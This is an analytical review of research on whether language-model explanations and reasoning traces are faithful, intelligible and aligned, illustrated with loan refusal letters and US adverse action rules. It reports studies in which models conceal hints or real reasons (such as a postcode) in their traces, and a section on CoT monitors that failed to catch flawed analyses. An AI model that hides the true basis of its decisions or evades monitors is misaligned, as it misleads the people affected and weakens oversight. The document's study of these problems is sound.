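The interpreter skips the comments, so Lyu goes too far in describing the whole text, comments included, as a faithful explanation. One comment in Martin's program includes the fact that a week has seven days, which the code never uses. Lyu also sorted 100 errors on school maths problems by cause. In 24 of them, the question in the comment was right but the code failed to answer it, so someone who read only the comments would have got a false account. In 49, the question itself was wrong, which even a reader who can't program could notice.

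The method was also more accurate than step-by-step prompting on nine of ten datasets when used with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On the school maths problems, it scored 72.3%, compared with 63.3%. When Lyu removed the interpreter and had the model state the result of its own program, accuracy on those problems fell by 50.8 points. The model could write a good program and then give an answer that didn't follow from it, as can also happen when a model writes steps and then answers. Newer models calculate far better, so the drop would probably be smaller today.

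The method did worse on only one dataset, which had questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The model supplied the densities of pears and water from memory, and the solver only compared them. The method would have the same weakness in loan decisions. If the bank's policy allows exceptions for applicants in stable circumstances, the model has to decide whether to write `stable = True` or `stable = False`. The applicant's postcode could determine that choice, and the solver would still apply the policy correctly. Lyu acknowledges that the translation stage remains opaque.

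Translation is still the weak point in newer systems. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) adds a fallback to looser logic partly because models make errors when they translate into formal languages. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures how often a solver accepts a planning problem that no longer matches the original task. When a model used the solver's error messages to repair its translation, more translations ran, but far fewer of them were true to the task. "Faithful" here means true to the problem, which is closer to source faithfulness.

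Solvers can still make the written reasoning more reliable. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers and found it sound in 72% of cases when a small Llama model worked step by step, and in 85% when a solver helped. The check measured the quality of the steps, but when an answer didn't come from the solver, it doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach it.

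### One sequence for the answer and the explanation

A model that has already answered may make up an explanation to fit. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, try to prevent this by generating the two separately. If *H* is the conversation up to and including the question, the model produces:

- a reasoning sequence *R* from *H*
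- an answer from *H*, *R* and the command "ANSWER"
- an explanation from *H*, *R* and the command "EXPLAIN"

The sequence can be very short. One task applies fictional lending rules to real US mortgage applications, and the sequence for one applicant was 1,0,0,0,1. The first 1 means that the loan was more than 79% of the property's value. The three 0s mean that income, age and debt ratio were not above their thresholds, and the final 1 means that the lender issued the mortgage. The explanation states the same checks in sentences.

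Cahlik and colleagues trained five open models to imitate these rules and a randomly generated decision tree, which sorts each pair of numbers into one of two classes using up to seven comparisons. They tested each model on 200 cases. Agreement is how often the answer and the explanation ended in the same class. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Reasoning sequence | Answers correct (%) | Explanations correct (%) | Agreement (%) |
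|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | No | 45.0–52.0 | 97.5–99.5 | 43.5–50.5 |
| Random tree | Yes | 71.5–87.5 | 71.5–87.5 | 99.5–100 |
| Mortgages | No | 81.0–86.5 | 93.5–99.0 | 82.0–87.5 |
| Mortgages | Yes | 97.0–100 | 97.0–100 | 100 |

Without the sequence, the explanations almost always described the random tree correctly, but the answers were no better than chance. The explanations therefore matched the standard but accounted poorly for the answers. With the sequence, the explanations and answers agreed more, partly because the explanations got worse. Cahlik and colleagues suggest that the compressed sequence was less thorough than a full explanation, so the models made more mistakes in it and then repeated them in both the answer and the explanation.

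Agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. On the mortgage task, both outputs were nearly always correct, so they would nearly always have agreed even if they were unrelated. The shared mistakes on the random tree are better evidence. Llama 3 8B was right 74.5% of the time in both outputs. If the errors had been independent, the outputs would have agreed about 62% of the time, but they always agreed. This suggests a common source, which could be the written sequence or an internal computation that feeds both outputs.

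*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two definitions of faithfulness. Under the consistency-based definition, a chain of reasoning is faithful if its steps and answer match the correct chain. Under the intervention-based definition, it is faithful if the later steps follow the change when a researcher replaces a step with a different value, even one that contradicts the question. Only the second definition can be used to distinguish step-by-step reasoning from a justification written afterwards.

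Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped digits in Llama's sequences, and almost all of the changes carried over into the explanations and the answers. Both outputs therefore depended on the sequence, which is good evidence that the explanations described what the answers were based on. But the researchers flipped the final digit as well as the earlier ones, and the answer may just copy the final digit. To learn whether the checks on income and debt determined that digit, they would have to flip only the digits for those checks and let the model write the rest of the sequence again.

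### Whether a trace is an explanation

Reasoning models write their steps and then answer, with no solver to guarantee that the answer follows from the steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that such a trace is not in itself an explanation of the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also treated them as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

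They set three conditions for a faithful trace and give evidence that traces break each of them:

- Its steps must be sound. In one case, a model calculated a triangle's longest side as 16, when the correct value was 13, and later used 13 without comment. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.
- Its steps must affect the answer. A model can still give 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12".
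- It must disclose all the relevant influences. Hint experiments show that traces often don't. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, part of its computation resembles looking up an approximate sum, but it describes carrying digits as children learn to do.

They think this happens because language models compute many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text. Even a well-meant account could describe only one of several routes to the answer.

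The soundness condition is questionable. It implies that an accurate record of bad reasoning is unfaithful, so Martin's program would fail this condition. It seems better to call that program a faithful account of a mistake. The argument depends on the other two conditions.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, give the best reply, that omitting something is different from misrepresenting it. Any account short enough to read must omit most of what happened inside the model. They ran other tests on traces that had failed a hint test. In one, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it unlearn individual steps, then checked whether its answer changed. For one small Llama model, at least half of the traces they could check this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. So a trace can omit the hint and still contain content connected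 to the answer.

Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and one kind of hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 traces. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of traces would also reach about 89% with 16 independent traces, and a user normally sees one.

An earlier essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, adds that we shouldn't expect an answer to depend on the trace alone, since people's decisions don't depend only on the reasons they state. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sets an even lower standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asks only whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might.

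The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace can still give enough insight for a particular task, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. Whether a trace is good enough depends on which omissions its user can tolerate. A refused applicant loses nothing if the trace leaves out how the model read the numbers on the form, but loses a lot if it leaves out that the model used the postcode, even if every step about income also played a part. Barez and colleagues therefore seem right that anyone who offers a trace as an explanation has to test it first.

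### Dependence between steps

A trace also implies something about its own structure. If it reads "the debt ratio is 45%, the limit is 40%, so refuse", a reader will assume that the refusal rests on those two figures. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, test such assumptions as follows:

1. Another language model reads the trace and finds, for each step and for the answer, the smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it. This set is its semantic support.
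2. *D*₁ is how much the original model's predictions of the words in that step change when it receives only the support instead of all the earlier steps.
3. *D*₂ is how much those predictions change again when the model loses the support too and has only the problem.

unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

Suppose the loan trace also remarks that house prices in the area are falling, but this remark is not part of the support for the refusal. If removing it shifts the model's predictions by 0.3, and removing the two figures then shifts them by 0.9, the unfaithfulness of the answer is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. Adding up *D*₁ and *D*₂ over all the steps gives a score for the whole trace. Liu and colleagues also define inefficiency, the share of the total dependence that belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer. A trace can be faithful but inefficient if the model really did go through such steps.

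To check the measure, a Qwen model was told that an expert had approved a particular answer and instructed not to mention this. On hard maths problems, the unfaithfulness score for the answer rose from 2.9% to 6.2%, while the score for the whole trace barely changed. A secret outline of the solution instead raised the score for the whole trace, from 26.0% to 32.8%, on questions that combine several facts. The measure therefore gives some indication of where a hidden influence acts, although some of the other shifts were only about one percentage point.

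The more uncertain a model was about the wording of its answer, the more unfaithful the answer tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Part of this correlation may be built into the measure, since removing text can hardly change a prediction that the model is sure of with or without that text. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct, so checking answers cannot replace checking traces.

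Liu and colleagues also trained models to be more faithful, with little success. On one maths dataset, a small Qwen model scored 17.3% before any training, 19.8% after ordinary training on its own correct solutions, and 19.7% after training that also targeted faithfulness. When the faithfulness training was combined with removing useless steps, the model scored 18.3%.

Both *D*₁ and *D*₂ leave the original problem in the prompt, so they miss any influence that goes straight from the problem to the answer. This matters for loans, because a postcode in the application could decide the case without appearing in either quantity. The measure also relies on a language model to judge semantic support. Three different models largely agreed in their judgments, but people may read traces differently. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at working out which sentences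 affected which.

### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in models that control self-driving cars. Such a model receives camera images, describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then outputs a path for the car.

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the written steps cause the action. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, even if the camera image favours staying in the lane. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the scene, the written steps and the path to be consistent with one another, which a judge can assess without intervening. They prove that a mechanistically faithful model would pass every consistency check by a perfect judge. The reverse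 doesn't hold, for the same reason that self-consistency doesn't prove faithfulness.

Their mechanistic definition is probably too strict for driving. It allows the image to affect the path only through the written steps, but "turn right" doesn't specify how sharply to turn, and a safe driver has to keep looking at the road. This is the same objection as in the 2024 essay, that an action needn't depend on the stated reasons alone. A more realistic test would be whether changing the written manoeuvre changes the path in the expected direction.

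In practice, they work with the behavioural kind. They first compared two versions of a driving model called Alpamayo on 200 scenes. Extra training often brought the path closer to the human driver's even when the reasoning trace stayed the same or got worse, which suggests the path didn't depend much on the trace. They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge five links, such as whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, and rewarded a planning model for satisfying the critic. On driving scenes from Germany, this model's traces passed all five checks 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only on the accuracy of its path. Its paths were about 4% further from the human driver's. Google's Gemini model both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final traces, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini tends to judge traces.

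Foutter and colleagues came closest to a causal test when they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. One planner wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes, which they describe as 1.6 times the rate of the best-known competitor. That is five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. Every model failed in more than 90% of scenes.

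### Readable traces and useful traces

A reasoning trace that helps a model may be hard for people to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compares several kinds of trace as training data and reports how people rated them. Training on the long traces of DeepSeek-R1 improved accuracy most, but people rated these traces lowest for predictability, comprehensibility and apparent faithfulness, and found them the most tiring to read. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were the easiest to read but helped the models least. Summaries of R1's traces were easier to read than the originals, but training on them gave lower accuracy.

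Lyu's experiments partly fit this pattern. Removing the plain-language comments, the text that most helped human readers, made little difference to the model's accuracy on three of the four datasets tested. On the fourth, a set of questions about family relationships, the comments were essential.

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning trace to other models, after removing any statement of the final answer, and measured how often the models then reached the same answer. On medical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25% without traces to as much as 66% with shared ones, including agreement on wrong answers. QwQ-32B was right 38% of the time with its own traces and 30% with those of a much smaller model.

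They also had 15 researchers in computing or healthcare rate traces from four set-ups, and the traces that produced more agreement between models got better ratings. With only four set-ups, this is weak evidence at most. It doesn't contradict the finding about R1, because a text that makes a good training example may not be a good guide to a single answer. Nor does agreement between models show that a trace is faithful, since the false letter about low income would lead another underwriter to refuse the loan too.

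### What each property gains

Using a solver improves faithfulness the most, but only for the part of the decision that the solver makes. This is useful when the rules are arithmetic and someone can check the input figures, but much less so when the model has to judge something like stability. For reasoning that stays inside the model, the flipped-digit results are the best evidence that an explanation and an answer can share a source, but they come from models trained on narrow tasks with fixed rules.

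None of these experiments compared the models' reasons with those of experts, so the evidence on alignment is thin. In T-FIX, the more elaborate prompts scored lower than a plain request, although the format they imposed may explain the lower scores. A bank could get alignment more directly by having its staff write the lending rules as code, so that the reasons are the bank's own, and letting the model fill in only the figures.

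Intelligibility has the weakest support, because these studies collected ratings but didn't test whether readers could predict the model's next decision. Using a solver adds a further difficulty, because its guarantee covers the code but not the comments, which are all that most applicants could read.

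## Studies that measure several properties of the same explanations

Most of the experiments so far measured only one property, which makes their results hard to combine. If one study finds that self-explanations are unfaithful and another finds that readers like them, the two may have used different models, tasks and kinds of explanation. Scoring the same explanations for several properties avoids this problem and can also show whether the tests measure different things.

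### What separate measurement requires

Suppose the bank collects 500 refusal letters from several models and gives each letter four scores. Two measure faithfulness, one by changing the factor that the letter cites and one by deleting it. The other two measure alignment, one by comparing the letter with an underwriter's reasons and one with the lending policy. If faithfulness and alignment are separate and the tests are good, the two faithfulness scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with either alignment score. The table shows invented correlations for three possible outcomes.

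| Pair of scores | Separate properties | One property under two names | Unreliable faithfulness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for faithfulness | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both for alignment | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One for each (average) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Separate properties can be correlated, as height and weight are. If most of the bank's models base their decisions on income and debt, a letter that gives the true reason will usually match the policy too, which would explain a correlation of 0.30.

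A low correlation is not enough to show that two properties are separate. In the last column, faithfulness and alignment look almost unrelated, but the two faithfulness tests don't agree with each other either, so the low figure may be nothing but noise. A standard formula from psychology gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

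Reliability here is the correlation between a test and a repeat of the same test. If two properties have a true correlation of 0.8, and the tests that measure them have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.31.

The other requirement is that someone can change one property without changing the others by the same amount. Rewriting a technical letter in plain words should make it more intelligible without changing its faithfulness. Some changes will affect two properties, such as replacing "income" with "postcode" in the false letter. But if every change that raised one score raised the other equally, there would be little reason to report both.

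### Readers' ratings that move together

Psychologists routinely check questionnaires this way, but researchers rarely do it for explanations. One exception is *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), in which 166 people compared two explanations of why an AI system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One was a short text by ChatGPT, and the other highlighted words in the review. Participants answered 13 questions about which explanation they preferred, covering six qualities such as understandability, trust and satisfaction.

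People's answers agreed well across questions, whether the questions were about the same quality or different ones. Understandability had a correlation of 0.99 with satisfaction and 0.97 with trust. Only mental effort was weakly correlated with the other qualities, at 0.21 to 0.35. The people who found the text easier to understand were almost exactly those who trusted it more, so the questionnaire could not separate understandability from trust.

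The design probably contributed to this. Someone who preferred the text overall could choose it for every question, and mental effort may have differed from the other qualities partly because it was the only one where choosing an explanation meant criticising it. But many studies measure understandability with questions like these, so a high rating may show only that readers liked an explanation, as with the fluent answers in Feustel and colleagues' study.

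*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 automatic tests and found some so highly correlated that they may be redundant. By contrast, *DocXEval* (2026) found two faithfulness measures that had no correlation with the others. Those two were also unreliable at telling explanation methods apart, so the lack of correlation is more likely due to noise than to a newly discovered kind of faithfulness.

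### Alignment and faithfulness of the same rationales

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, measured the alignment and faithfulness of lists of important words. Some lists were self-explanations, and others came from methods that calculate each word's importance from the model's attention weights or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They 

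measured alignment as the F1 score for overlap between the listed words and words that people had marked. For faithfulness, they measured how often the model's answer changed when they hid the listed words.

The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after it was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence mentions five children and the second mentions ten, people mark "five" and "ten".

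| Source of the words | Overlap with people's words (F1, %) | Answers changed by hiding them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Attention | 42.1 | 43.7 |
| Input × gradient | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| Saliency (gradient only) | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Random choice | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| People | 100 | 50.0 |

The two scores mostly rise together. Across the four methods and the three models that Fayyaz and colleagues trained, the correlation between the scores is about 0.83 on this task and 0.78 on a fact-checking task. This makes sense because a model that has learned a task well will often depend on the words people consider important. In seven of the nine combinations of trained model and task, hiding the words people had marked changed more answers than hiding the words selected by any of the four methods.

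The self-explanations are the exception. Mistral's lists matched people's choices better than random words did, but hiding the listed words changed fewer answers than hiding random words. The lists may be reasonable but have little to do with the model's decisions. The result could also be due to the models sometimes listing too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to hide.

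On the third task, identifying a medical worker's occupation from a short biography, the correlation is only about 0.25. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 100 biographies and the methods changed between 9% and 19% of answers, so a few texts could change how the methods rank. These correlations are also between averages, so they don't show whether the individual lists that matched people best were also the most faithful.

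Comparing faithfulness scores before and after training can be misleading. Before training, Mistral gave nearly the same answer to every sentence pair, and hiding the entire input changed none of its answers. The saliency method therefore scored 0% for faithfulness, although its F1 was already 46.5. After training, its faithfulness score was 50% and its F1 was 49.7. The initial 0% shows only that the test could not work on a model that ignored its input, so the rise to 50% is not evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

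On the biographies, training raised Mistral's F1 for input × gradient from 40.1 to 45.4, while the share of answers that changed when words were hidden fell from 28.4% to 16.8%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned additional cues, so it could answer without the hidden words. If so, the explanations may have been as faithful as before.

The study also measured alignment on the models' explanations of the correct answer, but faithfulness on their explanations of the answer they had given. So when a model was wrong, the two properties were measured on different explanations.

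### Faithfulness and usefulness

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared reasoning traces that Llama 2 70B wrote under five ways of prompting. They used four tests:

- For robustness, they paraphrased the trace and checked that the answer stayed the same.
- For faithfulness, they inserted a mistake into the trace and checked that the answer changed.
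- Also for faithfulness, they changed the question so that a different answer became correct, and checked that the new trace mentioned the change.
- For utility, they measured how much the traces helped a much smaller model learn to answer the questions.

The researchers' own method, SEA-CoT, samples several traces and keeps the one that best supports the majority answer and shares the most words with the question and answer. It had the best average over the four tests, but its results on the two faithfulness tests differed. It did well when the question changed and poorly when the trace contained a mistake. The method that did best with mistakes, which has the model criticise and revise its own work, was weak at the task itself. Yeo and colleagues think it scored well because it changed its answers easily. A model that does this will look faithful in the mistake test and fragile in the paraphrase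 test, whatever its traces are like.

SEA-CoT's success on the test with changed questions has a similar problem, because part of its gain in faithfulness may come from repetition. A trace failed that test only if it shared no words with the change, and SEA-CoT selects traces that repeat the question's words. Yeo and colleagues average the four scores, which hides these differences.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether faithful explanations are more useful, but again to a model rather than a person. They put six solved examples with explanations into a prompt and measured how many new questions the model answered correctly. With four models and six question sets, they compared randomly chosen self-explanations with the most and least faithful ones, as measured by two tests. The table shows the average change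 in accuracy relative to random choice.

| Self-explanations in the prompt | All six sets (points) | Without the school maths set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful, test 1 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Most faithful, test 2 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Least faithful, test 1 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Least faithful, test 2 | −4.1 | +2.8 |

Neither test shows a consistent link between faithfulness and this kind of usefulness. Over all six sets, the least faithful explanations seem to do some harm. But most of the harm under test 2 comes from school maths, and without that set the least faithful explanations helped more than the most faithful ones. Most of the remaining harm under test 1 comes from one model that lost 55 points on one set.

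The faithfulness scores are too doubtful to show that the two are separate, as this result might suggest. The tests disagreed on about half of the explanations. Test 1 counted only its top-scoring quarter as faithful, so if the other test passed half of the explanations, the two would disagree that often even if they were unrelated. The models had also originally got all the example questions wrong, and the researchers then had them explain the correct answers. Those explanations can hardly be faithful to how the models reached their own answers.

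Dhaini and colleagues also tested explanations written by people, which provide better evidence. These explanations don't describe any model's reasoning, but on both question sets that included them, they were at least as helpful on average as randomly chosen self-explanations. An explanation can evidently help a model without being faithful to it.

### No study of all three properties

We found no study that scores faithfulness, intelligibility and alignment on the same explanations, though one may exist. The closest is *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which examined three commercial models on medical questions. It tested faithfulness by removing elements mentioned in the trace and by adding hints. It also compared experts' ratings of faithfulness and safety with laypeople's ratings of usefulness and trust. These ratings don't measure whether people understood the answers or whether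 the answers met expert criteria, so the study would not cover intelligibility or alignment even if all its tests and ratings used the same answers.

Other studies come less close to measuring several of these properties separately. T-FIX compares its alignment scores only with accuracy, and simulatability tests combine faithfulness and the reader's understanding into a single score.

Adding a line for faithfulness to an expert scoring sheet wouldn't fill the gap. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that such sheets, which were designed for doctors and medical students, assess the written reasoning but don't establish that it produced the answer. It recommends a companion study that intervenes on the model. The bank could do this with a few hundred letters. It would run two perturbation tests on each letter, ask applicants to predict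 the model's next decision, and compare the stated reasons with two independently written lists of criteria. All of these steps have been done before, though together they are more work than most papers attempt.

### Faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor

AI developers increasingly use monitors, which are people or other models that check a model's outputs for errors or misbehaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to argue that a faithful reasoning trace may still be of little use to a monitor, and that a monitor's success doesn't mean the trace is faithful. Monitorability resembles intelligibility to the monitor, but it concerns one particular thing the monitor has to detect.

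The first study used 200 tasks in which DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. As evidence of faithfulness, Li and colleagues showed that probes trained on the model's internal activations could detect whether a reasoning trace contained steps such as identifying a flaw. However, classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the trace reflects how the model reached its verdict.

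They then removed the part of the activations that a probe associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed parts at random (p = 0.051). The model had originally identified a flaw in 27 cases, and it no longer did so in 13 of these (p = 0.034).

The monitor, a jury of three OpenAI models, received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 new cases its accuracy was 0.42, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 0.53. The jury also scored below this baseline for two larger models. Across the original model and the two larger ones, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

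In one case, DeepSeek claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program underestimate the space it needed and cause an overflow. The jury accepted this, but the overflow could not happen because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

This study shows that the jury performed poorly. It is much weaker evidence that the traces were faithful but not monitorable, because nobody established that they were faithful. The intervention suggests that something inside the model affects both its verdict and its text, but it doesn't show that the text describes how the model reached the verdict. Also, the jury had to judge whether the analysis was correct, and a faithful trace can describe a mistaken analysis. Li and colleagues note that comparing an analysis with the reference answer doesn't depend on the trace being faithful.

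The second study gave the model a hint that an expert endorsed a particular answer, which was wrong. The model gave the endorsed answer on 112 of 398 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint. A monitor then judged whether the hint had changed the model's answer, given the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It was right in all 22 cases, 11 of which were changed answers. But it could have done this without the trace, just by checking whether the model's answer was correct, because every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right.

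Seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the effect failed. Li and colleagues say these failures don't show that no such part exists or that the traces are unfaithful. Of the traces they examined, 73% mentioned the expert. So the monitor succeeded, but the faithfulness of the traces remains unknown, and there isn't enough evidence to say that the two properties diverged.

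To show that two properties are separate, a study has to find an explanation that has one and lacks the other. It would come close if a model changed its answer and its trace didn't mention the expert, because the trace would be unfaithful by the standard of the hint experiments but the monitor could still detect the change. The reverse case would be a trace that passed several faithfulness tests but that a competent monitor couldn't use, perhaps because it was too long or too technical.

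The case studies therefore don't prove the argument, but it doesn't really depend on them, because someone who claims both properties has to test both, even if they usually go together. Li and colleagues propose that researchers list every link a claim depends on and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the loan letter, the bank would have to report separately whether the letter gives the real reason for the model's decision and whether applicants draw the right conclusion from it. A satisfaction survey tests neither link, so both would still be marked as assumed.

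### Training for faithful self-explanations

Researchers can test the second requirement by training a model to improve one property and measuring how the others change. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They added a word or a hint to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might answer "Why did Jordan stay late to finish a colleague's report?" with "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is added. They rewarded the model for mentioning the addition in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not.

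Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between an addition's influence on the model's answer and its mention in the explanation, so a model that always mentions the addition scores zero. For inserted words, training raised the score to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints about what the user believes, they report scores of 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen after training, but they report the same figures for a different kind of training, so one pair may be a mistake.

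That other training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at it, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55, but their explanations still didn't mention the words that mattered. Detecting an influence and disclosing it are apparently different skills, and a developer has to train disclosure directly.

The reward's effect on the other properties is mostly unknown. The rewarded models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they treated the added word as having no influence. Cheah and colleagues warn that shorter explanations may leave out context that people need to check a decision. They could also be easier to understand, but only a test with readers would show whether they are. Cheah and colleagues did not measure plausibility, people's preferences or the change in task performance. Since the reward concerned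 only the added word, an explanation could earn it while misstating every other reason.

They did check for one shortcut, copying the question in order to mention everything in it, and found no significant increase in copying. Not every study includes this check. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had models revise their explanations without any training. In the best version, the model received a list of the five input words that its attention weights marked as most important, and the rate of unfaithful explanations fell from 54.8% to 36.0%. But the test checks whether the explanation mentions a word inserted into the input, and the feedback may prompt the model to include that word. A loan letter revised this way might well mention the postcode without making clear how it contributed to the refusal.

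Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured both faithfulness and plausibility. Their faithfulness score, like CC-SHAP, compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. They trained models to prefer explanations with a high score. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average faithfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and accuracy hardly changed (70.3% to 69.7%). Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, drawn from all the models and datasets, on a scale of 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

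Faithfulness rose a little and plausibility did not change, which is consistent with the two being separate properties. But the plausibility ratings were almost at the top of the scale before training, so they could not have risen much, and 80 explanations are too few to detect a small fall.

A bigger problem is that the faithfulness score depends on how word importance is calculated. Models that Admoni and colleagues trained using one method of calculating it improved mostly when scored with that same method. When two of the methods ranked the same five explanations of a question, they chose the same best one about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures. On this evidence, the two methods fail the first requirement, because both should measure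 faithfulness but they disagree about which explanations are most faithful.

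## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

A US lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Duties like this apply even though researchers still disagree about how to test an explanation, and they show which of the three properties institutions demand of systems already in use.

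### The adverse action notice

The US duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating its principal reasons. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of them in its *Comment for 1002.9*.

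The interpretation requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must also include every factor that was a principal reason. The false letter about low income would break this second rule even if the model had given income some weight, because it omits the postcode.

According to the regulation's appendix, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender also can't meet the requirement by ticking a reason on a sample form if that reason wasn't a factor it actually used. The models in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage study had to choose from nine codes, none of which mentioned the neighbourhood. A lender that used those codes in its notices would have to add a reason to the list if the neighbourhood had affected its decision.

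Shanklin and colleagues connect the demand for faithfulness to the notice's two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which won't work if a lender can give an innocent reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. The notice is also supposed to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances, and a false reason would lead them to change the wrong things.

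But a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" in the notice instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice that listed only "postcode" would probably be acceptable too, though it would name the right factor without explaining how the model used it.

### Two lawful notices for one refusal

The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. Under the interpretation, a lender may use either of two methods, or any other that gives substantially similar results. In both of these methods, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

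Suppose the bank uses a simple points system with a pass mark of 160, and its notices name two reasons. An applicant scores 110.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, first method | Shortfall, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Debt ratio | 35 | 45 | 60 | 10 | 25 |
| Credit history | 25 | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 |
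| Length of residence | 20 | 25 | 40 | 5 | 20 |

The first method gives income and credit history as reasons, and the second gives debt ratio and length of residence. The two notices have no reason in common, though both methods are accepted. How the system works is clear, since it only adds up points. The notices differ because the methods compare the applicant with different people.

Naming all four factors would remove the conflict here, but real systems often use many more, and the interpretation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

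### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

More complex models raise a further problem, because factors can have effects in combination. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for such models that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. For example, several measures of past borrowing become "credit history".
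2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch changes the model's risk score.
4. Do this for every possible order of switching, and average the results for each factor.
5. Name the factors with the largest averages.

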